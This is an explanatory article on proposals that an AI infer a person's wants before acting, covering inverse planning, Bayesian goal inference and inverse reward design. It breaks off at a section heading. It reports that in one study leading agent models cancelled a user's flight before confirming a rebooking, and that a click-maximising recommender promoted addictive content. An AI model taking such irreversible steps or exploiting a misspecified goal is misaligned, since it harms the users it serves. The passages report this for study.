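# Inverse Theory of Mind: should an AI have to infer what people want before it acts?

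## What the proposal asks of an AI

Inverse theory of mind is one name for a proposed rule that an artificial intelligence (AI) system must work out what a person wants before it does anything on that person's behalf. In the strictest version, the system must work out everything the person wants and represent it as a single mathematical object called a reward function. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want them to. It responds to an old worry in that field that a machine can carry out an instruction exactly and still do something that the person who gave it would hate. The proposal is called "the requirement" below.

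Ana tells a household assistant to "clear the desk", which is covered in papers. The assistant does not know whether she wants to keep the papers or throw them away, and her instruction fits both. If it bins them, it may destroy something she needs. If it moves them to a drawer, she may be stuck with clutter she wanted to get rid of. Under the requirement, the assistant has to find out which she wants before it acts. Versions of the requirement differ a great deal in how much the assistant has to find out and how sure it has to be.

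### Theory of mind, run backwards

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. According to *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), the term entered psychology with the question "Do chimpanzees have a theory of mind?", and developmental psychologists then adopted it. The "theory" is an internal model or set of rules for recognising mental states that nobody can see directly, not a scientific theory. The same paper reports a complaint that the concept has grown too broad, which is why some researchers prefer "mind reading" or "mentalizing". The proposal requires only the part of theory of mind that deals with what someone wants.

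"Inverse" refers to the direction of the reasoning. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish two kinds of model. A forward model predicts what a person will do from assumptions about their beliefs, goals and desires. An inverse model infers those beliefs, goals and desires from what the person did. Suppose Ana has finished with her tax return and believes the papers on her desk are spare copies. A forward model predicts that she will recycle them. Using an inverse model, an assistant that saw her recycle a similar sheet yesterday might conclude that she has no use for such papers.

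It might also be wrong, because actions depend on beliefs as well as desires. If Ana thought the sheet was a copy when it was the original, her action is no evidence that she wanted to lose the original. The inverse model therefore has to evaluate possible desires and beliefs in pairs. It also needs to contain a forward model that predicts what someone with a given pair would do, since that is the only way to tell whether the pair explains the action. Probability theory makes this exact, but the idea does not depend on the formulas.

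People take the backward step all the time, usually to predict something new. *Obstacles to mindreading* (benwr, 2026) describes a diner who sees a man at another table eating with evident pleasure, infers that the man was seeking that food, and orders the same. The diner could not have made that choice from a record of past behaviour alone. Similarly, a list of what Ana did with last week's post does not cover today's papers, but a correct guess about what she was trying to achieve might.

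Ho and Griffiths call inverse inference "a necessary step" for any agent to coordinate with people or assist them. Most people who work on assistance would accept this fairly modest claim. The proposal also requires the inference to come before the action.

### What "what a person wants" can mean

"What a person wants" can refer to their intent, their preferences or their welfare. Intent is what someone is trying to achieve with a particular request or action. A preference is a ranking of one outcome over another, and a person has many that no single request reveals. Welfare is how well the person's life goes for them, which may not improve when they get what they intend or prefer.

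Ana's intent might be to have a bare surface to work on this evening. She might prefer keeping her sister's letters to having an empty drawer, and a quiet house to a spotless one. For her welfare, it might be better to deal tonight with an unpaid bill in the pile that she would rather forget. An assistant that clears everything except the bill, and leaves it in the middle of the desk, may be promoting her welfare, but it is not doing what she asked, and she may not want an assistant that behaves this way. A rule requiring the assistant to infer what Ana wants does not, without further argument, permit it to act on what would be good for her.

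A reward function is a rule that gives each state or outcome a number for how good it is, and it is meant to capture all of a person's preferences at once. Economists and psychologists more often call it a utility function. The classical result behind it, as Ho and Griffiths describe it, is that if an agent's choices satisfy certain conditions of rationality, a function that assigns a number to each possible outcome can represent its preferences. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent should then take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome.

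A programmer can write such a function for chess in one line that scores a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. Ana's function would need numbers for the letters kept, the letters lost, her health, her friendships, the fate of strangers she cares about, and every combination of these. The numbers would also have to reflect her trade-offs, such as how much mess she would accept to avoid a small risk of losing a letter. Nobody has written down a function like this for a real person, and Ana could not state her own.

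A policy, by contrast, is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action. "Put loose papers in a box and ask about them at dinner" is part of a policy. An assistant could have a good policy for desks while knowing little about Ana's reward function. It could also know her reward function perfectly and still make a mistake if it took her sister's letters for advertisements.

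Some writers doubt that a reward function is the right target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a "preferentist" approach, whose theses include the idea that a utility or reward function can represent human preferences and that people's behaviour approximately maximises it. The paper argues that alignment research should stop treating preferences as basic. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that simple utility functions hide the rational structure of human values, in which some values generate others. A machine could use this structure to infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If the assistant knows that Ana loves her sister, it has some reason to think she values the letters, even if it has never seen her touch one. These objections count most against a version of the requirement that insists on the complete function,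 since that function may describe Ana poorly.

### Strict, threshold and continuing readings

The requirement that "an AI must infer what the human wants before it acts" leaves open how much the AI must infer, how certain it must be, and whether it stops inferring once it starts acting. Depending on the answers, the requirement could produce an AI that hardly ever acts or one that behaves much like a considerate person.

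On the strict reading, the assistant may not touch the desk until it knows Ana's whole reward function. Learning that she wants the letters kept would not be enough, because clearing the desk might damage something else she cares about. This requirement is appealing because an assistant that knew everything she valued could not overlook any of it, but nearly all of that knowledge is irrelevant to a pile of papers.

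It is also unclear what counts as an action. Asking Ana a question interrupts her, watching her takes away some of her privacy, and doing nothing leaves the desk as it was. If all of these are actions, the assistant cannot gather the evidence it needs before it is allowed to act. A usable strict rule has to exempt observation and questions. Whoever writes the rule must then decide how intrusive these may be, which already requires some idea of what Ana would mind.

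Under the less demanding threshold reading, the assistant only needs to know enough for the action at hand. This requires an action gate, a rule that blocks an action until the system meets some standard of certainty about what the human wants. The standard can rise with the stakes. The assistant needs little certainty to move the papers to a box that Ana can open again, but a lot to shred them. Some actions don't depend on whether she means to keep the papers. For example, if there is a dirty coffee cup among them, the assistant can wash it, because that is right in either case.

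The threshold reading is much closer to how a careful human helper behaves, but the assistant still has to know something about what Ana values to judge what is at stake, and it can be wrong about that too. Moving her papers into the box looks harmless only if nothing is lost by it. If she had spent the afternoon laying them out in order, the "reversible" option would undo her work. Someone must also choose the threshold.

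On the continuing reading, the assistant acts on its best current estimate and keeps inferring as it acts, with no threshold to meet first. Asking Ana a question is one of the actions open to it. It might box the papers, notice her going back to the box twice in an hour, and conclude that it should have left them out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets up the best-known mathematical version, the assistance game, in which a robot is rewarded according to the human's reward function but does not know at the start what that function is. One could fairly say that this is no longer the requirement, since "before" now means only that each action draws on whatever the machine has inferred so far.

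In practice, a threshold assistant and a continuing assistant will often do the same thing. Neither is likely to shred the papers, the first because a rule forbids it and the second because it estimates that the risk of destroying something precious outweighs the benefit of a tidier room. They differ when that estimate is bad. A machine that is confidently mistaken about Ana will shred the papers, and a gate helps only if it checks something other than the machine's own confidence.

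Much of the confusion between the readings comes from conflating how much a system tries to learn with how much it must know before it acts. A system can try to learn the whole reward function without ever treating its estimate as final. Writers who describe such a system can seem to defend the strict reading when they are defending the continuing one.

### The label and the nearest proposals

"Inverse theory of mind" is not an established name for any of these rules. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for a technique in recommender systems, the software that decides which products or content to show someone. The system uses a language model to reconstruct, from a record of a person's online shopping, which options were on the page at each click. The model then proposes several beliefs that might explain why the shopper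 picked one option over the others, and condenses them into a written profile. The system has no rule about holding back until the profile is good enough.

The results still give some idea of how much can be inferred from behaviour. The system had about 275 actions per shopper, and each profile cost about $79 in model use. With a profile, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted the shopper's exact next action 25.7% of the time, against 19.1% without one. The system had more trouble inferring personality. Across 46 shoppers, the inferred traits had an average correlation of only 0.10 with the shoppers' own reports, and the confidence interval included zero. Giving every shopper the group's true average score would have produced smaller errors. Chen and colleagues call the step from browsing to personality "under-determined", because different personalities can produce the same clicks. Shopping clicks are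 limited evidence, and a household assistant could see and hear far more. But inferring a reward function would also mean working out far more than five personality scores.

Langley, Cirstea and colleagues come closer in spirit to the requirement in their review of theory of mind in humans and machines. They call the ability to infer human mental states a prerequisite for integrating AI into society, for example in healthcare and autonomous cars. This is a condition on a machine's abilities, so a car could meet it and still brake for a pedestrian before working out what the pedestrian wants, as everyone would presumably prefer.

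Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes building theory of mind into a language model and then giving the model a motive of kindness, defined as maximising the reward functions of all the individuals it knows, for all time. The objective adds up everyone's expected future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. This is broader than even the strict reading, since the assistant would have to consider Ana's flatmate and sister as well as Ana.

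Hewson grants that a model cannot have perfect information about other people's reward functions and will have to estimate them, but does not require the model to wait until its estimates are good. The estimates rest on the assumption that other people's rewards and policies resemble the model's own. In a conversation, the model swaps the names on the messages and predicts what it would say in the other person's place. It is doubtful that a language model resembles Ana closely enough for this to work, and Hewson reports no experiments. Hewson also lists as a limitation that the paper does not explore how to extend the approach to inferring the reward functions of others, which is the part that matters most to anyone hoping to satisfy the requirement.

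Theory of mind could also be used earlier, in training. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between two answers, and the usual method records which answer a person chose but not why. Developers could instead treat each choice as evidence about the person's beliefs and desires, and keep revising their estimate of these as the person's circumstances change. A model trained this way might guess better about Ana's papers, but it could still act on a poor guess, so the requirement would remain necessary. Hewson acknowledges that a system that can simulate what people think is also better placed to manipulate them.

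The wording closest to the strict reading is in *Art*, a self-published 2026 essay by Haskins. Most of the essay presents a theory of art as "compressed intent", in which a viewer appreciates a painting or a bridge by working back from the visible decisions to the maker's goals. Haskins then proposes giving machines the same skill and calls for architectures that "reverse-engineer our hidden biological reward functions". They would infer humanity's reward function more than any one person's. A follow-up post, *The Ghost Scale*, reports a computer simulation that mostly supported the theory, with some failures, but a simulation of the theory is weak evidence about how a real AI system would behave.

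Haskins's essay belongs with the continuing reading, although its call to reverse-engineer reward functions, taken alone, could be read as a demand that machines learn the whole function first. Haskins recommends cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced. In the essay's account, the machine operates under "permanent epistemic uncertainty" about what people want and keeps updating its probabilities as it observes them. If such a machine also had to be certain before acting, it would never act, and Ana's desk would stay as it is.

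## How goals and beliefs are inferred from behaviour

An assistant that has to find out what Ana wants needs a way to infer it from her actions, and an action gate needs the result as a number. The most developed method is inverse planning, which tries out pairs of desires and beliefs, as any inverse model must, and favours the pairs that make the observed actions likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as an account of how people understand one another. The wider theory that people reason about minds by the rules of probability is called Bayesian theory of mind.

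Computer scientists developed much the same method in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that infer a reward function from behaviour, usually so that a machine can imitate or assist the person it has observed. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, cite a 2019 paper by Julian Jara-Ettinger for the view that theory of mind simply is inverse reinforcement learning, because an observer infers someone's rewards by assuming that they acted as well as their beliefs allowed. Ho and Griffiths point out that cognitive scientists want to explain how people learn so much from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge, while engineers tend to have large sets of expert demonstrations, but an assistant in its first week with Ana has only a few observations.

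### The forward model and its inversion

The calculation starts with a forward model of a person with a reward function R and beliefs b. For each action a available to her, the model computes Q(a), the total reward she can expect, given her beliefs, if she does a now and acts sensibly afterwards. Q includes an action's drawbacks as well as its benefits, so a long walk to the filing cabinet lowers the Q of filing.

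If the model assumed that people always choose the action with the highest Q, one slip would be enough to mislead it completely. Ana might knock a letter into the bin with her elbow, and the assistant would become certain that she did not want it. Most models therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′))

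Here exp is the exponential function, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions so that the probabilities add up to one. The parameter beta (β) controls how reliably the person picks the better action. When beta is 0, every action is equally likely, so an observer learns nothing from the person's behaviour. As beta grows, the person comes closer to choosing the best action every time. Some papers, such as *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), define Q as a cost instead of a reward and put a minus sign in front of it, which is equivalent.

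Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

P(R, b | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, b) × P(R) × P(b)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each pair of wants and beliefs once the observer has seen the actions. P(R) and P(b) are the priors, the probabilities before any action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer computes the right-hand side for every pair and rescales the results to add up to one. Multiplying P(R) by P(b) assumes that a person's wants and beliefs are independent. This assumption fails for wishful thinkers, for whom the observer needs a single prior over pairs of wants and beliefs.

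When the person acts several times, the likelihood P(actions | R, b) becomes a product with one factor for each action. Her beliefs can change between actions as she sees the results, so a full model infers a history of beliefs rather than a single b.

### Ana's desk in numbers

Suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities, that Ana wants to keep the papers or to discard them, and gives each a prior of 0.5. The action that fits her wish has a Q of 1 and the other has a Q of 0. Beta is 2, and exp(2) is about 7.39. If she wants to keep the papers, the probability that she files a given sheet is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 0.881. If she wants to discard them, it is 0.119.

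After Ana files one sheet, the assistant compares 0.5 × 0.881 with 0.5 × 0.119 and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives "keep" a probability of 0.881. After she files a second, the likelihoods are 0.881 × 0.881 and 0.119 × 0.119, and the probability of "keep" rises to 0.982.

An action gate set at 0.95 would open at this point. If beta were 0.5, the same two sheets would raise the probability of "keep" only to 0.731, and Ana would have to file six before the gate opened. Nobody can observe her beta directly, and it enters the formula only as a multiplier of Q, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling how much she cares.

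Chatbot training relies on the same assumption. Developers ask people which of two answers is better and fit a reward function to their choices. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard approach uses one fixed beta to represent how noisy the feedback is overall. The paper proposes varying beta so that comparisons that a bias has probably distorted count for less.

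Beliefs make a large difference to the result. Suppose Ana bins a sheet instead, and the assistant does not know whether she took it for an original or a spare copy, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. If she wants to keep her originals and thinks this is one, she bins it with probability 0.119. Otherwise, either because she takes it for a copy or because she wants to discard everything, she bins it with probability 0.881. The probability that she wants to keep her originals then falls from 0.5 to 0.362. An assistant that ignored her beliefs would have put it at 0.119 and might well have started binning the rest of the pile.

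The formula also divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list. Ana may want to keep the papers until her tax return is settled and then shred them. If she does, and the list omits that wish, the assistant can become 98.2% sure of "keep" without having considered what she wants.

The inference also depends on which actions are listed as available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows that the Boltzmann formula follows from a few axioms, one of which requires that the relative probability of two actions does not depend on what else is available. Pitis offers the axioms as rules for designing artificial agents, not as a description of people, and warns that this axiom fails when actions resemble each other. For example, if a second, identical bin is put next to Ana's desk, the formula treats it as a new option, and the probability of "keep" when she files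 a sheet rises from 0.881 to 0.925. The extra bin makes the assistant more confident, although it is not evidence of what she wants.

### Whether people reason this way

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested the theory against human judgement in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Participants watched animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican). In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck as he leaves his office. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation.

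Baker and colleagues' model gives each truck a utility, subtracts a small amount of utility for every step, and tracks what the student can see. In the first experiment, 16 participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed was in the far parking place, and the analysis covered 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 participants watched someone search among three food carts and judged where the carts were without seeing them. This experiment had 19 scenarios. Baker and colleagues chose the beta that best fitted the participants' answers, which was 2.5 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second.

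They also tested three simpler models. One assumed the actor always knows the true situation, one assumed walking takes no effort, and one used only cues from the actor's motion, without modelling mental states. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human judgement, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
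| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor knows the true situation | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The desires column matters most for the requirement to infer what people want. A model that cannot represent false beliefs is worse at inferring what the student wants, so an assistant that only needs to know what Ana wants still has to consider what she believes. Motion cues did about as well as the full model on beliefs, but this required fitting ten separate weights to the data, and 48 in the second experiment.

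The fit is also coarser than a correlation of 0.91 suggests. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks the far spot and comes back". The model predicted very well how people's judgements of desire differed between types, but within a type its predictions had almost no relation to their ratings.

A bigger limitation is that the triangle has no real food preferences, so the experiments show only that the model agrees with human observers, who could be wrong in the same way. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They suggest that people may well walk towards food efficiently, but that observers could expect the same rationality in areas where people plan badly. An assistant built on the model might therefore misread Ana's pension decisions even if it interprets her trips to the filing cabinet quite well.

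### Failed plans and false beliefs

Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random slips. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) relies on it and acknowledges that it covers only non-systematic deviations. But many human errors are systematic. People fail to think far enough ahead, misunderstand how things work, and forget. Researchers have built separate models for each of these errors.

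*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to infer people's goals even when they plan poorly. Its algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), models a person who looks for a plan until a limited search budget runs out, carries out the resulting partial plan, and then plans again. In one of the paper's puzzles, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its key on the first door to get closer, when it should have collected two other keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. A method that assumes people only pursue goals they can still achieve would rule out the blue gem. SIPS infers that the agent wants the blue gem, because someone who wanted it and did not look far ahead would behave this way.

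In a pilot study, eight people judged the agent's goal in ten such runs, six of which involved inefficient or failed plans. SIPS's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with their judgements, compared with 0.51 for a standard Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning. Another test used puzzle runs by five people whose goals the researchers knew, so it measured accuracy rather than agreement with human judges. Three quarters of the way through a run, SIPS ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a game of stacking lettered blocks into words. Guessing would have scored 33% and 20%, since there were three possible gems and five possible words.

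False beliefs about how the world works are a different problem. Suppose Ana feeds her sister's letters into the shredder because she thinks it is the scanner. An observer who assumes that she understands the machine will conclude that she wants the letters destroyed, and each further letter she shreds will strengthen that conclusion. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) proposes inferring what the person expects her actions to do. The algorithm first watches someone perform tasks whose goals are already known, and looks for mistaken rules about how the world works under which the person's actions would have been nearly optimal. It then uses those rules to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown.

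Twelve people tried this on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the algorithm inferred that they expected a slower game. To assist them, it worked out where a player expected each button press to take the craft and fired whichever thruster would actually take it there. With this help, they crashed less and landed successfully more often. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. In a simulation described in the appendix of *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, the user behaved as if inertia did not exist, and the algorithm recovered that belief.

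The method depends on tasks with known goals. Reddy and colleagues say it could in principle work without them, but learning the correct beliefs then usually becomes too difficult. In their simulations, a rival algorithm that learned rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs. An assistant could use the method on Ana only if it already knew what she wanted on some occasions. Whether behaviour alone could ever distinguish wants from errors is a separate question.

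Later work has added other kinds of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some apparently irrational behaviour by imperfect memory, so an observer could consider that Ana binned an envelope because she forgot what was in it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like. Boltzmann rationality alone cannot represent them, because it describes someone who pursues fixed rewards imperfectly. The paper also assumes that a person's estimate of her own rewards approaches the truth over time. If Ana has never lived with a clear desk, her first few choices may be poor evidence of what she will turn out to prefer.

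### Instructions as evidence

Ana also said "clear the desk", which the calculation has so far ignored. Bayes' rule can be applied to an instruction as it is to any other action, by estimating how likely she would be to say those words if she had a given goal. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CLIPS that does this. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both herself and the assistant, and mentions only the most important parts of it. A language model estimates how likely she would be to express each possible plan in the words she used, and CLIPS multiplies this by the likelihood of her actions.

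In one test in a simulated household, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She gives no number, but the plates imply three of each. In another test, a player in a maze asks for one red key, but the gem she is heading for requires two, so CLIPS fetches both.

In the maze problems, which had four possible goals, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both actions and instructions. The average was 0.55 with the instruction alone and 0.31 with actions alone, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. The 100 human participants averaged 0.67, and CLIPS's inferences about goals correlated with theirs at 0.93. Programs that followed the instruction literally chose the wrong help far more often than CLIPS did. GPT-4V, a vision and language model from 2023, scored 0.29 without any inverse planning, though this is weak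 evidence about current models.

These results count against any version of the requirement in which the assistant only watches. The players' words were much more informative than their movements, and the two together were more informative than either alone. However, the researchers wrote the problems so that context would help resolve the ambiguity, and they used a simulated player instead of a human to measure how much time the assistance saved.

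CLIPS also shows that an assistant should not treat its own behaviour as evidence of what a person wants. Suppose an assistant has stood idle for five minutes, and its model treats everything that happens in the room, including this idleness, as part of Ana's plan. The assistant may then infer that she has a goal she needs no help with, and stay idle. CLIPS avoids this by inferring goals only from what the human does and says.

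### Why the computation is expensive

All these experiments had short lists of goals, as they must, because the number of combinations grows very fast. If there are ten papers on the desk and Ana may want to keep or discard each one, she could have any of 1,024 sets of wishes. If she may also believe each paper is an original or a copy, there are 1,024 sets of beliefs, and more than a million pairs of wishes and beliefs. The observer also has to work out what someone with each pair would do, which is hard even for one pair. Baker and colleagues note that exact planning by an agent who sees only part of its surroundings is intractable in general, and they used approximate solvers even for a campus with three trucks.

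The people being observed also reason about other people's minds. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives the example of Zoe, who runs into Ali at a bar and concludes that he probably works nearby. The next day she wants to meet him again, so she picks a bar near his likely office. To predict her choice, an observer has to model how Zoe models Ali. An ordinary Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities linking them, cannot represent this because one inference is nested inside another. The paper uses a programming language called memo, which allows this nesting.

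The assistant faces the same difficulty once Ana knows that it is learning from her. She may file a sheet slowly and conspicuously to teach it, which can help a great deal. Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which people crossed a grid where they lost points on some coloured tiles. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm estimated the tiles' values better from people who were trying to show them to an observer than from people who were just doing the task. But if the assistant models Ana modelling the assistant modelling her, it has to end the chain at some point. CLIPS ends it immediately by assuming that the person makes one plan for both of them and expects the assistant to do its part.

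Other approximations reduce the amount of planning. SIPS makes partial hypothetical plans and extends each one only when the person has acted beyond its end. In a cybersecurity puzzle with 20 possible goals, this took an average of 28 seconds per step, compared with 1,069 for the standard method, which plans for every situation in advance. In a small taxi puzzle with 125 states, however, the standard method was faster and, late in each run, more accurate, so the shortcut is worthwhile only when the problem is large.

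SIPS also uses particle filtering, which keeps a limited sample of hypotheses, discards those that fit the evidence badly and makes more copies of those that fit well. Because it may discard the correct hypothesis early, the algorithm can bring back goals that later look plausible. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) extends this to goals that nobody has listed in advance. In the block-stacking game, seeing an "i" placed on an "n" suggests the word "pink", which the program then tests by inverse planning. Similarly, an assistant that sees a tax form at the top of Ana's pile could use it to suggest possible goals and then test them.

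### Adding language models

For older systems, researchers had to write out the possible goals and actions, and the rules of the environment, by hand. Since 2025, most new work has used language models for some of this. For example, a language model can generate "doing her taxes" as a possible goal for a person sorting papers in January.

Gelpí and colleagues have a language model propose hypotheses about what a person wants and estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. They then apply Bayes' rule outside the model, using ordinary arithmetic. They tested the method on a version of the food-truck problem in which someone walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and goes to a Chinese one. Among 20 hypotheses, the combined system assigned a 48.4% probability to the correct one, that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The same language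 model, GPT-4o, assigned it 1.2% when asked directly. Doing the arithmetic outside the language model helped the smaller models most.

In a more open-ended test, a character called Alice ate plain food three times, for reasons such as illness or a lack of choice, and chose Thai food once. When prompted directly, GPT-4o assigned a probability of 62.2% to the hypotheses that she likes plain or comfort food, and 4.7% to two of her true preferences. The combined system assigned 37.1% to those two preferences. This is the right kind of caution for an assistant, although 37.1% is too low to meet any sensible threshold for acting.

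The results were less consistent on a benchmark about people looking for things in a flat. The combined system answered 67.5% of the questions about goals correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. When the person searching had a false belief, it scored 46.6%, while an earlier inverse-planning system reached 68.0%. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped hypotheses. An assistant that guesses at Ana's wishes from her age or accent could then weigh the evidence rationally but have only bad guesses to choose from.

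In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn a description of the situation into a small program containing the rules of the environment and the person's possible goals and beliefs. An inverse-planning engine then infers which goals and beliefs are likely. The researchers retested the food-truck scenarios and added maze puzzles in which the picture stayed the same while the written rules changed, so that a key might open only doors of a different colour. The system matched human judgements better than OpenAI's o3 on every set of problems, even though it used a much lighter language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The match was significantly worse when the language model worked out the answers from its own program without the engine. The instructions specified which actions were possible, but an assistant in Ana's study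 won't be given that information.

GPT-4o and o3 are now old models, and newer ones may need less help with the reasoning. The more lasting change is that machines can set up more of the method themselves. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes recent systems that decide which mental states matter to a question and how those states depend on one another, which researchers used to do separately for each type of problem. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses language models to propose and evaluate the other things a person could have done. Standard tests of inverse planning supply these alternatives, but a real observer has to come up with them, and the second bin by Ana's desk shows how much the inference can depend on them.

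Some of these shortcuts make the resulting probabilities harder to use. The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) takes its likelihoods from a language model and in practice selects the hypothesis with the highest score. That is enough to answer a test question, but deciding whether to act also requires knowing how far that hypothesis leads the others. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) keeps the whole distribution. Its robot helps a person build a structure that the two see from different sides. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal and compares this with what the person has done. The robot uses the resulting probabilities both to plan its movements and to talk to the person. The probabilities are still only as good as the language model's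 predictions, and if those are wrong, a robot that relies on them to decide when to act can act too early.

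## The case for settling intent before acting

A system that acts too early cannot always start again. Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent would check that such a seat was available before cancelling. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentAbstain* that leading models cancelled first and then discovered that no suitable seat existed. The models accurately told the user that the rebooking had failed, but by then the traveller had no flight.

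Requests nearly always leave something out. When an agent guesses at the missing part, it makes what *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls "an implicit decision on the user's behalf". If Ana asks an assistant to clear the desk but doesn't say where the papers should go, an assistant that starts at once decides that for her.

More capable machines may make this worse. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues that people are more likely to trust capable systems with consequential work, and that such systems are better at exploiting any gap between the goal someone specified and the goal they had in mind. For example, a recommendation system that is good at maximising clicks can end up promoting addictive or extremist content because its goal was badly specified. Hadfield-Menell also gives general conditions under which optimising any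 fixed, incomplete description of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person, because the things included in the description compete for resources with the things left out.

An AI could resolve many misunderstandings by trial and error if every mistake could be repaired. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger of irreparable mistakes with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without trying one. The paper's solution is to let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what to do.

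Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could certainly avoid one. If the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn from examples and lessons carry over between similar situations, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk, compared with the mentor's, shrinks towards zero. The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also have to get useful work done. These proofs are probably the best formal support for checking with someone before an irreversible step.

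### Why a stated objective is only evidence

Having people write down exactly what they want may not solve the problem. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that even a carefully written reward function is only evidence of what its designer wants. In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which her reward function does not mention, and drives straight through it.

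Their method infers the reward function Alice had in mind from the one she wrote, which they call the proxy. It assumes that designers tend to write proxies that work well in the places they were thinking about:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward that a robot following the proxy could expect to earn in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with the choice of a reward function as the action. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true reward functions. Since there was no lava in training, Alice would have written the same proxy whether her true reward function penalised lava or ignored it, so the proxy is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

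Suppose Ana has given her assistant a standing instruction to bin whatever is on her desk, and so far it has found only old newspapers there. She would have given the same instruction whether she wanted everything cleared off the desk or just the newspapers. When her sister's letters turn up there, the assistant can't tell from the instruction whether she wants them binned.

Uncertainty alone was not enough to protect the robot, because if it maximised expected reward, it would behave exactly as if the average of the candidate reward functions were the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had it sample reward functions from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst-case reward. In simulated grid worlds where 5% of the test terrain was lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the proxy reward literally, even when it had no lava detector. It did less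 well when the reward depended on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target, because it then had to infer the reward from those labels.

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on their work, adds that the set of possible true rewards need not match the set of proxies the designer could write. Ana may want something she can't easily put into an instruction.

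Inverse reward design is a strong argument against taking instructions literally, but it does not establish that a machine must know what people want before it acts. The robot in the grid world reaches the target without ever finding out what Alice wanted. An assistant that can ask questions needs a rule for when to ask them.

### Three action gates

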